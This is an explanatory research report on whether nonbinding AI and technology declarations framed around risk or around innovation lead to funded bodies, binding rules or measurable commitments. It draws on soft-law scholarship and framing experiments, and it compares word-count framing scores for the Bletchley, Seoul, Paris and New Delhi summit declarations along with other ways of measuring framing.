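# Does the framing of nonbinding technology declarations predict what institutions do afterward?

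## What are nonbinding technology declarations, and what counts as follow-through?

A nonbinding technology declaration is a public text in which governments or other bodies jointly state aims or promises about a technology without taking on legal duties. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on one about artificial intelligence at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, sets out an agenda on the risks of the most capable AI models. In February 2026 a larger group endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, whose main themes are wider access to AI and economic growth. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had adopted it, while India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92.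 The United States and China endorsed both texts.

Neither text has legal force, so much of its value depends on what the signatories do next. They may set up and fund an office, pass a law, make a narrower promise that outsiders can check, or do nothing. One possible explanation for the difference is whether the drafters presented the technology as a danger to contain or an opportunity to spread. Researchers can test whether this framing predicts what signatories do, but they must first define the terms.

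### Soft law and the reasons for choosing it

Lawyers classify declarations as soft law, meaning instruments that set expectations for conduct but that no one can enforce in court. Not all of them accept the term; the jurist Prosper Weil held that such obligations are "simply not law at all". Guzman and Meyer (2010) quote him in *International Soft Law* but argue for a middle position. They define soft law as nonbinding rules or instruments that either shape how states read binding rules or contain promises that create expectations about future conduct. They place it on a spectrum between treaties and purely political positions, and say it matters less as the commitment weakens.

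*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) attributes part of the disagreement to whether scholars take the viewpoint of a judge or a negotiator. A judge settling a dispute has to decide whether a text is binding. A negotiator also chooses how precise the wording is and whether a body will supervise compliance, and vague wording or a lack of supervision can weaken even a treaty. Declarations are nonbinding by definition, but one can still be much firmer than another because they differ in wording and supervision.

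Such texts are common. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) assembled two databases containing more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements from the United States alone, and they argue that these agreements increasingly overshadow treaties. For a long time no statute required the US executive branch to collect them or report them to Congress, so any count of what came of them starts from an incomplete list.

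The most practical reason for governments to choose a nonbinding text is speed. Shaffer and Pollack note that such soft instruments are easier to negotiate and intrude less on sovereignty in sensitive areas. Governments also avoid ratification, the domestic approval that a treaty usually needs and that a legislature may refuse.

States may also choose soft law because they don't know whether a rule that suits them today will suit them in five years. For a fast-moving technology, this is probably the most important reason. Under what Guzman and Meyer call the delegation theory, soft law lets some states abandon or reinterpret a rule with lighter consequences than they would face under a treaty, so the rule can evolve without formal renegotiation. The drawback is that lighter consequences also tempt states that simply want to cheat.

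Guzman and Meyer add an argument they call loss avoidance. When a state breaks a binding rule, it loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, and the injured state does not gain what the violator loses. Moving from soft to hard law therefore deters some violations but increases the joint loss from each remaining violation. States choose soft law when the added expected loss exceeds the benefit of deterring violations. In the simplest cases, every state wants to coordinate, so any agreed focal point will do and this tradeoff doesn't matter.

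Shaffer and Pollack argue that states sometimes promote new soft law to undermine rules they dislike, especially where powerful states disagree about who gains and who loses. Backers of such a declaration may be content if nothing follows. Even without this motive, the absence of a treaty need not mean the declaration failed, since the negotiators may have judged a nonbinding form better for the purpose.

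### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides the standard vocabulary for how firm a commitment is, using three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their behaviour under the procedures of international law. Precision is the degree to which the rule states unambiguously what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have authorized a third party to interpret, apply or carry out the rule.

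Each dimension has its own scale. Obligation ranges from an unconditional legal duty to an explicit denial of any intent to be bound. The parties to the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on European security and human rights, denied any such intent by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. The lowest level of precision is "Impossible to determine whether conduct complies". Delegation for making and applying rules ranges from only a forum for negotiations, through monitoring and publicity, to binding regulations and central enforcement.

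An agreement's legal force, precision and delegation of authority can vary separately. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its content urged action only in general terms. The Montreal Protocol, adopted two years later, was binding and precise but delegated little authority. Agenda 21, the long action plan from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, had no legal force, but it set out detailed norms and left relatively weak UN agencies to implement them.

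Declarations all impose little or no legal obligation, so they differ in form mainly in their precision and delegation. These differences can be mistaken for effects of framing. If a declaration about danger also names an agency and a deadline, and a funded office appears a year later, the office may be the result of the named agency and deadline rather than the framing. More precise wording doesn't always change behavior more. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. A sign that reads "drive slowly" may slow them more than a limit of 55.

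In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) calls binding agreements contracts and nonbinding ones pledges, and he recognizes no half-binding law in between. An agreement's substance (how much policy change it demands) and structure (how it provides for monitoring and for dealing with noncompliance) vary by degree. He leaves precision out because he doesn't consider a precise rule inherently better than a general standard.

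In these terms every declaration is a pledge, but a pledge can be demanding and closely reviewed. For example, the committee of supervisors behind the 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital says its conclusions have no legal force, yet national regulators wrote the accord's standards into their own rules.

*Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) summarised Andrew Guzman's position by comparing a treaty to a promise on special red paper, which everyone understands to mean that the promise is very serious. Governments can signal the same seriousness in other ways, such as staking their reputation on a public pledge. Raustiala agreed up to a point. The evidence at the time did not settle how much legal form matters, and Abbott and colleagues observed only that the care states take over wording suggests that they, at least, believe it makes a difference.

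### Risk, innovation and the texts that fit neither

Framing is the way a text defines a problem and so suggests what should be done about it. A declaration is risk-framed if its main stated purpose is to prevent or limit harm, and innovation-framed if its main stated purpose is to develop a technology, spread it or gain from it. The Bletchley text is risk-framed even though it opens with the opportunities of AI, and the New Delhi text is innovation-framed even though it has a passage on secure AI. Framing does not depend on legal form, since a government can express the same concern with danger or growth in a declaration or a statute.

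Two more classes are needed. Mixed texts give harm and benefit about equal weight, often because their drafters had to compromise to reach agreement. Rights-framed texts are mainly meant to protect what people are entitled to, such as privacy, dignity or equal treatment. UNESCO's 1997 Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights is an example.

Counting rights texts as risk texts would spoil the comparison, even though both tend to restrict what people may do with a technology. Human rights declarations draw on a long tradition of treaties, courts and monitoring committees, so a drafter who wants to turn one into binding law has models to copy. If the two classes were merged, follow-through that this tradition made easier would be wrongly attributed to risk framing.

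### When an outcome counts

Follow-through means that signatories or institutions later do what they called for in the declaration. It can take the form of a funded body, a binding rule or a measurable commitment, and each needs a threshold for counting as follow-through.

A funded body is an organisation or office with its own staff and an identifiable budget. It counts once an outsider can identify its staff and confirm from a government budget or published accounts that it has received money. Announcements of future money do not count, and neither do annual summits or networks of officials who meet occasionally and keep their old jobs. If a government gives the task to an existing agency, the agency counts only if it also gets new posts or separate funding.

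A binding rule is a treaty in force, a statute or a regulation that creates legal duties. The first of two checks is whether the rule is in force, since a signed treaty may not be. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union influenced behaviour without ever becoming binding. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Guzman and Meyer recount that the Reagan administration also declined to ratify it, but both countries voluntarily kept to its rules for several years.

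The other check is that a rule counts only if the relevant clause requires someone to do something or refrain from it. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, explains that the agreement is a treaty under international law, but not every provision in it creates a legal obligation. The same is true of older treaties. Under the International Monetary Fund's articles, for example, members must only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, a duty that is hard to breach.

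To count as follow-through, a binding rule must also have been made in response to the declaration. The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024, a year after the EU endorsed the Bletchley text, but the European Commission had proposed the act in 2021. A law in one signatory country counts as follow-through only for that country.

A measurable commitment is a promise specific enough that an outsider can tell whether it was kept. It names who will act, what or how much they will do, and by when. For example, outsiders can check a company's promise to publish its testing policy by a given date, but not a promise to support safe AI. A promise can be measurable and still be broken, so whether people make such promises and whether they keep them are separate findings. Investment pledges can also qualify, and counting only laws would miss them, which would be unfair to innovation-framed texts. Fortune,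 for instance, described the New Delhi summit week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

These outcomes don't always occur together, so combining them into one score would hide the differences between them. The Helsinki accord led to a standing organisation, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which still relied on nonbinding commitments when Raustiala wrote thirty years later. Abbott and colleagues describe the original text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as "explicitly aspirational, not overly precise, and weakly institutionalized", but states later put much of its content into binding covenants. Moving content from soft law into binding rules is called hardening.

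All three outcomes are outputs: an office exists, a law is in force, or someone has made a promise with a date on it. They don't measure effects, such as whether harm fell or whether more people used the technology and benefited from it. Shaffer and Pollack take a related distinction from Raustiala, between compliance, where conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule caused the conduct. For example, a government that promised to cut emissions by a tenth just after its coal plants had closed for lack of customers would comply, but the promise would have changed nothing.

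Outputs are easier to verify than effects, which is the main reason to start with them. But nonbinding texts can slowly change what officials regard as normal conduct, and Abbott and colleagues think this can lead to customary law or more binding agreements. A count of bodies, laws and dated promises will miss this change until it leads to one of those.

### Why AI records are not enough

Hardening is often slow. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, but the two covenants that made most of it binding date from 1966 and came into force only in 1976. By the threshold above, the wait was 28 years. Governments moved faster on ozone, with two years between the vague convention and the precise protocol, but the convention was already a treaty.

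Modern declarations on AI date from about 2017. In December 2026, the Bletchley text is three years old and the New Delhi text less than ten months old. If neither has led to a binding rule, it may be too early or a rule may never come, and we can't tell which from the AI record. That record is more informative about funded bodies and measurable promises, which can appear within months. Studying binding rules requires fields where governments have had decades to act. Climate, biotechnology and the internet all have declarations that old, some about danger and some about opportunity.

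A pattern that holds in an older field such as climate policy is only moderate evidence about AI, because the industries, lobbies and periods of diplomacy are different. The older fields do help with a bias in the AI record. The emphasis at AI summits moved over time from risk toward adoption and growth, so the innovation-framed texts are on average younger and have had less time to produce anything. A simple count in 2026 would favour risk framing for that reason alone. It is fairer to compare declarations at the same age, for instance by asking what each had led to after three years and again after ten.

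## Why might a declaration's framing affect what follows?

Comparing declarations at the same age removes one distortion, but any remaining difference could arise because the wording changed what governments did or because governments chose wording that suited plans they already had. Those who think wording matters also disagree about which framing helps, partly because they have different outcomes in mind.

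### Why a warning might lead to action

People dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. A declaration framed around risk directs attention to possible losses, such as jobs or lives. If officials and legislators react as most people do, they should give up more to avoid a harm than to obtain an equal benefit, so risk framing should make it easier for an official to get staff or a new law.

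This argument is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh roughly twice as much as equally large gains. In an example from *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, people usually refuse an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20, and accept only when the possible gain rises to about $40.

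In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for responding to an imaginary disease that could kill 600 people. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other group read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. A and C describe the same outcome, as do B and D, yet about 72% of the first group chose the sure option and about 78% of the second chose the gamble, according to *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*.

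The basic findings of prospect theory have held up. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original methods with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the results on 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested 1,697 American adults and still found a framing effect when both options spelled out who would live and who would die, whereas most earlier studies had found that full descriptions removed it. The size of loss aversion is less stable. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (Walasek and Stewart, 2014) eliminated or even reversed it by changing the range of gains and losses that people saw.

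The disease problem is an awkward model for a declaration, however. Its two versions state the same facts in different words, whereas a declaration about AI accidents and one about AI and growth stress different facts. The loss wording also made people more willing to gamble. If ministers reacted the same way, a warning might make them less willing to accept the certain cost of an inspectorate and more willing to hope that the danger never arrives. The general finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains supports the case for risk framing better than this experiment does.

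Another argument comes from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in the Copenhagen School of security studies developed in the 1990s. In their account, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts the claim. Leaders can then justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers or spending without the usual scrutiny. A declaration might help a minister make the claim, because the minister can point to dozens of governments that have agreed the danger is real, but legislators may still not believe it. The measures may also be secret programmes or executive orders, which an outsider would have trouble counting as follow-through.

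Framing may also matter because someone has to notice a harm coming in order to prevent it. A government that names a danger therefore soon has to decide who will watch for it. Growth doesn't need monitoring in the same way, since firms can pursue it by themselves. Together, these arguments predict that risk-framed declarations lead to more monitoring bodies and more binding rules. The bodies should appear first, since a government can usually set up an office faster than it can pass a law.

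### Why a promise of gains might do better

Innovation framing might lead to more follow-through because of who gains and who pays. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that a policy with concentrated benefits and widely spread costs attracts organised supporters and few organised opponents, while a policy with concentrated costs and widely spread benefits attracts the reverse. Research funds and subsidies for computing power are of the first type, and the universities and firms that receive the money have reason to defend it at the next budget. Safety rules are usually of the second type, because a few companies bear the cost while each member of the public gains only a little.

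A declaration about growth also gives finance ministries and companies, which control much of the money, a reason to take part. It provokes less opposition because it doesn't directly threaten anyone's business. It should therefore be followed by more funding, more partnerships between governments and firms, and fewer binding rules. Any rules that follow should mostly remove obstacles, for instance by opening public data to companies.

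A weakness of this argument is that companies invest in a promising technology anyway. A firm that had already decided to build a data centre can announce it at a summit, which makes the pledge look like a result of the summit.

Both arguments could be correct, since one is mainly about offices that monitor and laws that restrict, and the other about money.

### Governments may only promise what they already intend

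The main alternative to both arguments is that framing has no effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the best-known version of this case, which concerns treaties, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars blamed most violations on ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or changes outside a state's control, and concluded that enforcement mattered little.

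Downs and his colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion, because states choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. They illustrated the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

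A compliance rate is of little use unless we also know how difficult the promise was to keep. Downs and colleagues called this the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggested estimating that baseline from conditions at signing or from the trend in the years before.

They then used a model of two states with 100% tariffs to show why deeper cuts need stronger enforcement. Both states gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods can sustain a 5% cut, but even threatening to return to them forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Where enforcement is weak, states that want to keep their promises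 will therefore make small ones, and their record of compliance will look excellent.

Several treaties fit this account. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty permitted a 40% rise in missiles with multiple warheads and left room for total weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Its limits largely matched what the two sides planned to build. Most of the cuts in emissions covered by the Montreal Protocol on ozone came before ratification. But Downs and colleagues admitted that some deep agreements seem to need little enforcement. The START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40%, though the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say what would have happened without the treaty.

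The argument also applies fairly strongly to declarations, because nonbinding promises have less of what Guzman and Meyer call "compliance pull". If weak enforcement leads states to sign shallow treaties, governments should make even shallower promises in a declaration with no enforcement, at least if they care about keeping them. When such a government sets up an office after signing, it probably already had the office in mind.

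A government that plans to create a safety regulator will press for language about danger, and one that plans subsidies will press for language about opportunity. These existing plans would then lead to both the framing and the follow-through, so the two would be correlated even if no official acted because of the text.

Governments face fewer consequences for breaking a declaration than for breaking a treaty, so they may sign ambitious texts that they have no intention of carrying out. We should therefore expect both modest promises that governments keep and bold ones that they ignore. A high rate of follow-through on a declaration may mean only that its promises were modest.

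This dispute is part of a wider one about where states' interests come from. As Shaffer and Pollack explain, constructivist scholars hold that states form their interests partly by dealing with one another, and that soft law can build shared norms. On that view, a declaration could change what a government wants. Rationalists assume that states choose instruments to serve interests they already have. Shaffer and Pollack lean toward the rationalists and expect soft law to develop into hard law mainly where powerful states agree on a common approach. That agreement is another candidate for the common cause.

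If existing intentions fully explain what governments do after signing, budgets and draft laws should often predate the declaration, and governments without such plans should do little afterward. If framing has its own effect, activity should rise after signing even among governments that had shown no earlier interest. Governments that signed texts with both framings, as the United States and China did at Bletchley and New Delhi, are especially useful for testing this, because the same government should respond differently to each text if the wording matters. The comparison is imperfect because governments and their priorities change between summits.

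### What happens when researchers change the framing

Experiments avoid the problem of common causes because researchers assign the texts at random. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent one on AI, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced version of an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

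This fits the prediction that warnings produce demand for government action, but the demand was vague. The warning raised support for regulation slightly, about as much as the optimistic and balanced statements did. Those two statements also raised support for innovation tax credits, by 3.3 and 3.6 points. A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the respondents about two months later found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups.

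Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a clearer difference between kinds of policy. They gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its environmental costs, or no text, and measured support on scales from -100 to 100. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by about 15 points, and the negative text raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5. This is roughly what the two arguments about framing predict, but the larger effect may have occurred because the positive text and the subsidy were both about energy efficiency in buildings.

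The most direct comparison of danger and opportunity framings is *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016), which reports two experiments with 1,675 participants in the United States. Participants read a case for climate policy based on reducing climate risks, on economic benefits such as innovation and green jobs, on stronger communities or on health. The differences in their support for policy, willingness to change personal behaviour and willingness to act as environmental citizens were small and statistically insignificant, even among people who doubted that climate change was serious.

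Bernauer and McGrath could not rule out that they had missed a real effect, but they thought it more likely that one more paragraph made little difference to participants who had heard competing claims about climate change for years and already had opinions. They allowed that people who know little about an issue may be easier to influence. This could explain why the AI studies found effects, since only 24% of the control group in the study by Battiston and colleagues knew that language models work by prediction. If so, framing should matter most in a technology's early years, before people have settled views.

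### Why ministries may react differently

Survey responses may not predict what institutions do, because respondents can state a preference without acting on it. In the three-country study, almost 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition on AI, but only about 3% did, although the link came late in the survey. A ministry that sets up an office has to take money from something else and defend that choice for years, whereas the effect of reading a short text had disappeared after two months.

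Officials are also unusually hard to surprise, because they negotiated the wording and know which arguments lost. They make decisions on behalf of other people, and *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* suggests that people deciding for others respond less strongly to gain and loss framing than people deciding for themselves. In government, several departments usually have to agree, and in some of them no one will have read the declaration.

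The closest evidence on policymakers comes from Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. They emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy, randomly varying the style and theme of the emails. Compared with basic information about the sender, a story raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. Some emails stressed technological competition and others ethics, and legislators engaged equally with both. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) gives the example of a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. But ethics is not quite the same theme as danger, and engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, so the study doesn't show whether framing affects votes or budgets.

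A declaration might also have effects that a survey cannot detect. Officials can quote it when they request funds or claim a subject for their department. If a text about danger goes to the interior ministry and a text about growth goes to the economy ministry, the government may set up different offices in response to each without anyone's opinion of the technology changing. Records of which ministry led the negotiations would help identify this effect, although a government may choose the ministry based on what it already wants to do.

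## How can the framing of a declaration be measured?

To test whether framing predicts follow-through, researchers have to classify each declaration before they look at what came of it, using a method that others can repeat. A reader who already knows that a declaration led to a safety office may remember the text as putting more emphasis on danger than it did. The four main methods are counting words, coding by hand, topic modelling, and classification by a language model.

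### Counting words from a fixed list

A researcher first writes one list of words that signal concern about harm and another of words that signal hope of gain. The lists have to be final before the counting starts, since it is easy to pick words that give the expected answer. The researcher then counts the matches in each text and combines the two totals into a score. A simple one is

score = log((R + 0.5) / (I + 0.5))

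where R is the number of risk terms, I is the number of innovation terms and log is the natural logarithm. The score is zero when the totals are equal, positive when risk terms are more common and negative when innovation terms are. A score of about 0.7 means roughly twice as many risk terms. Adding 0.5 to each total keeps the formula from breaking down when a text contains no words from one of the lists.

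Word counts are easy to produce and anyone can check them, but they ignore context. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of national AI strategies in the Gulf, counted a term the same way whether it appeared in a title, a statement of fact or a statement of what should happen. Words also change meaning over time. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that "safety" was rare on OpenAI's website in 2016–2018 and appeared in scattered phrases such as "people safety". Its use rose fivefold in 2023–2024, when it became linked to governance in phrases such as "safety security committee". A word list that suits texts from 2017 may therefore measure something different in texts from 2026.

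### Scores for the four summit declarations

The table applies the formula to four AI summit declarations. The Bletchley and Seoul texts come from the UK government, the latter published as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The Paris text of February 2025 is the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi text comes from India's Ministry of External Affairs. An asterisk stands for any ending, so "innovat*" covers "innovation" and "innovative". The counts include section headings but not titles or lists of signatories.

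| Term | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risk* | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| safe | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| safety | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| harm* | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| misuse | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| catastroph* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **R (risk terms)** | **40** | **16** | **7** | **0** |
| innovat* | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| opportunit* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| benefit* | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
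| growth | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| prosper* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| invest* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| productiv* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **I (innovation terms)** | **11** | **9** | **8** | **13** |
| **Score** | **+1.26** | **+0.55** | **−0.13** | **−3.30** |

The score falls at every summit, mostly because the declarations use fewer risk terms. The number of risk terms drops from 40 to none, while the number of innovation terms stays between 8 and 13.

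Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) correctly wrote that the New Delhi declaration does not use "risk" or "safety." It does not use "safe" or "harm" either.

New Delhi scores far on the innovation side, but the score is imprecise. Because the declaration contains no risk terms, its score depends heavily on the constant. Adding 1 instead of 0.5 would change the New Delhi score from −3.30 to −2.64, but the Bletchley score only from 1.26 to 1.23.

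The choice of words matters more. The New Delhi text has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI", but "secur*" is not on the list above. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quoted a sentence from that section as a sign that safety still played a part in New Delhi, whereas CEPA stressed that the section steers the response toward voluntary measures. Counting "secur*" as a risk term raises New Delhi to −1.10 and Paris from −0.13 to +0.11. It also adds a false match at Bletchley, where the only hit is "food security". "Adopt*" has a similar problem as an innovation term. It would add seven matches at New Delhi, but at Seoul and Paris it would match only references to the adoption of UN texts.

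The four declarations stay in the same order under all these changes, but the Paris text changes class under at least one of them, so it is best treated as mixed.

### Set phrases, names and summit branding

All five uses of "innovat*" in the Seoul declaration occur in variants of one formula, "safe, innovative and inclusive". Each use adds one risk term and one innovation term, which pulls the score toward zero. Without the formula, Seoul has 11 risk terms and 4 innovation terms, and its score rises from 0.55 to 0.94. Negotiators may have chosen the formula because each side could find its own priority in it, so it is some evidence of framing, but five repetitions aren't five times as informative as one. A researcher can report the score with and without the formula.

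Proper names cause the opposite error, because a text can contain more risk terms just by mentioning earlier meetings. Three of Seoul's eight uses of "safety" are parts of names, such as the AI Safety Summit, as is one of Paris's four.

A summit's name and speeches can also differ from what governments sign. The statement signed at the Paris summit contains the word "safety" four times and says that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", although CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* stated that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) more accurately reported that leaders talked mostly about competition, while safety, inclusion and sustainability remained in the communiqué.

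For the New Delhi summit, by contrast, IndiaAI's *About the Summit* lists a theme called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the signed declaration has the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". A draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated nine days before signing, already had the new heading and lacked the words "risk" and "safety". Someone who classified the summit by its website would therefore record a safety theme that the governments did not sign.

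A summit can produce several texts, which makes it unclear which one to score. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three outcome documents. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration scored above, but 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement the next day. The copy of that statement from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has a section on safety that calls for guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks". Researchers should therefore decide in advance which document represents a summit.

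### Coding by hand and checking agreement

Human readers can deal with much of this. In hand coding, a researcher writes a codebook that defines each class and gives examples of borderline cases. Two or more people then classify the same texts separately. The researcher measures how often they agreed, sharpens the definitions if agreement was poor, and has the readers settle the remaining disagreements. The researcher should keep the original codes, because the settled ones don't show how often the readers first agreed.

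The codebook question has to be about the text's main purpose. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) examined 74 national AI strategies and found that 71 supported AI research and 68 supported ethical use. Asking whether a text mentions ethics or research would therefore put nearly all of these strategies in the same class.

Coding declarations by hand is slow, and a summit's reputation may influence the coders. Removing names, dates and places from the texts first helps reduce that influence, although most specialists would still recognise the Bletchley declaration.

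Simple percentages overstate agreement, because two people who guess will sometimes choose the same class. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers classify ten declarations as risk-framed or innovation-framed. They agree that five are risk-framed and three are innovation-framed, and disagree about two. The observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.20. Together they have assigned 20 codes, 12 for risk and 8 for innovation. Two of those codes drawn at random would differ with probability (2 × 12 × 8) / (20 × 19), or about 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.505, or about 0.60.

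Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These readers agreed on 80% of the texts, but their alpha was below 0.80.

Now suppose the two coders agree that eight declarations are innovation-framed and disagree about the other two. They still agree 80% of the time, but 18 of the 20 codes are now the same, so the disagreement expected by chance is only about 0.19 and alpha drops to −0.06. This can easily happen with recent AI declarations, because nearly all of them may belong to one class. A sample for testing a codebook should include enough texts of each kind.

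Alpha also works with more than two readers, with missing codes and with ordered classes. When the classes are ordered, confusing "risk" with "mixed" counts as a smaller error than confusing "risk" with "innovation".

### Topic modelling

Topic modelling finds groups of words or sentences that tend to go together, without a preset list of topics. BERTopic, a widely used program, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups passages with similar numbers, and lists the words most typical of each group. A person then reads those words and names the topic.

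Topic modelling is useful for discovering themes that nobody thought to put on a list. It is a poor way to measure framing, because a topic doesn't show a text's attitude to its subject. A group of passages about AI in health care could be about misdiagnosis or about better treatment. The method also needs a lot of text, and most declarations are only a few pages long. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, considered topic modelling for a set of documents that included strategies from thirteen countries. It rejected the method because the documents were too few and too varied to give stable topics.

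*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling and hand coding to study 13 documents on AI from 2018 to 2025, eight from the EU and the rest from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. One legal researcher coded six by hand and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The team ran BERTopic on each of the 13 documents, and two members agreed on names for the topics. This gave 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common. The team merged the two sets of results into 157 concepts and sorted them into ten themes under four headings: technical issues, uses, risks and harms, and governance.

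The study found that EU documents moved from ethical principles toward compliance, enforcement and risk, while the other bodies tried to balance benefits and risks. It also found that different institutions use terms such as "trustworthy" for different values, which is a good reason not to rely on word counts alone.

But the study doesn't measure framing in the sense needed here. It gives no score for risk against innovation, and only one person coded the documents by hand, so agreement between coders can't be measured. It covers none of the four summit declarations, and its corpus includes a statute, a treaty and detailed guidelines. The EU's shift toward risk and compliance partly reflects a change in the type of document, since a law is bound to contain more about enforcement than ethics guidelines are. The study is also slightly inconsistent about which documents the researcher coded.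 The description of the method lists a UN report, but the results table has the Council of Europe convention instead.

### Classification by a language model

A language model can apply a codebook to thousands of pages. The researcher gives it the codebook's definitions and a text, and asks it to classify the text and identify the passage that supports its choice. People then code a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and the researcher compares the two sets of codes, ideally with the same statistic used to measure agreement between human coders.

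*Unmitigated?* (2026) used this approach to find mentions of AI risks in documents from the world's largest companies. The model and human coders had a Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, of 0.64 to 0.88 on whether a passage acknowledged a risk at all. Agreement between the human coders ranged from 0.43 to 0.72.

Models have done worse at judging degree. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) asked a model to score how closely AI safety policy documents matched, category by category. Its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 1 to 2 points on a five-point scale, even though the humans largely agreed with one another. A researcher would probably get better results by asking a model whether each sentence warns of harm and counting those that do than by asking it to rate a whole declaration.

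Labels that agree well on a sample can still lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and frames with some set-ups, so framing is among the harder tasks. Better models made fewer errors, but even highly accurate ones could still lead to wrong conclusions. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

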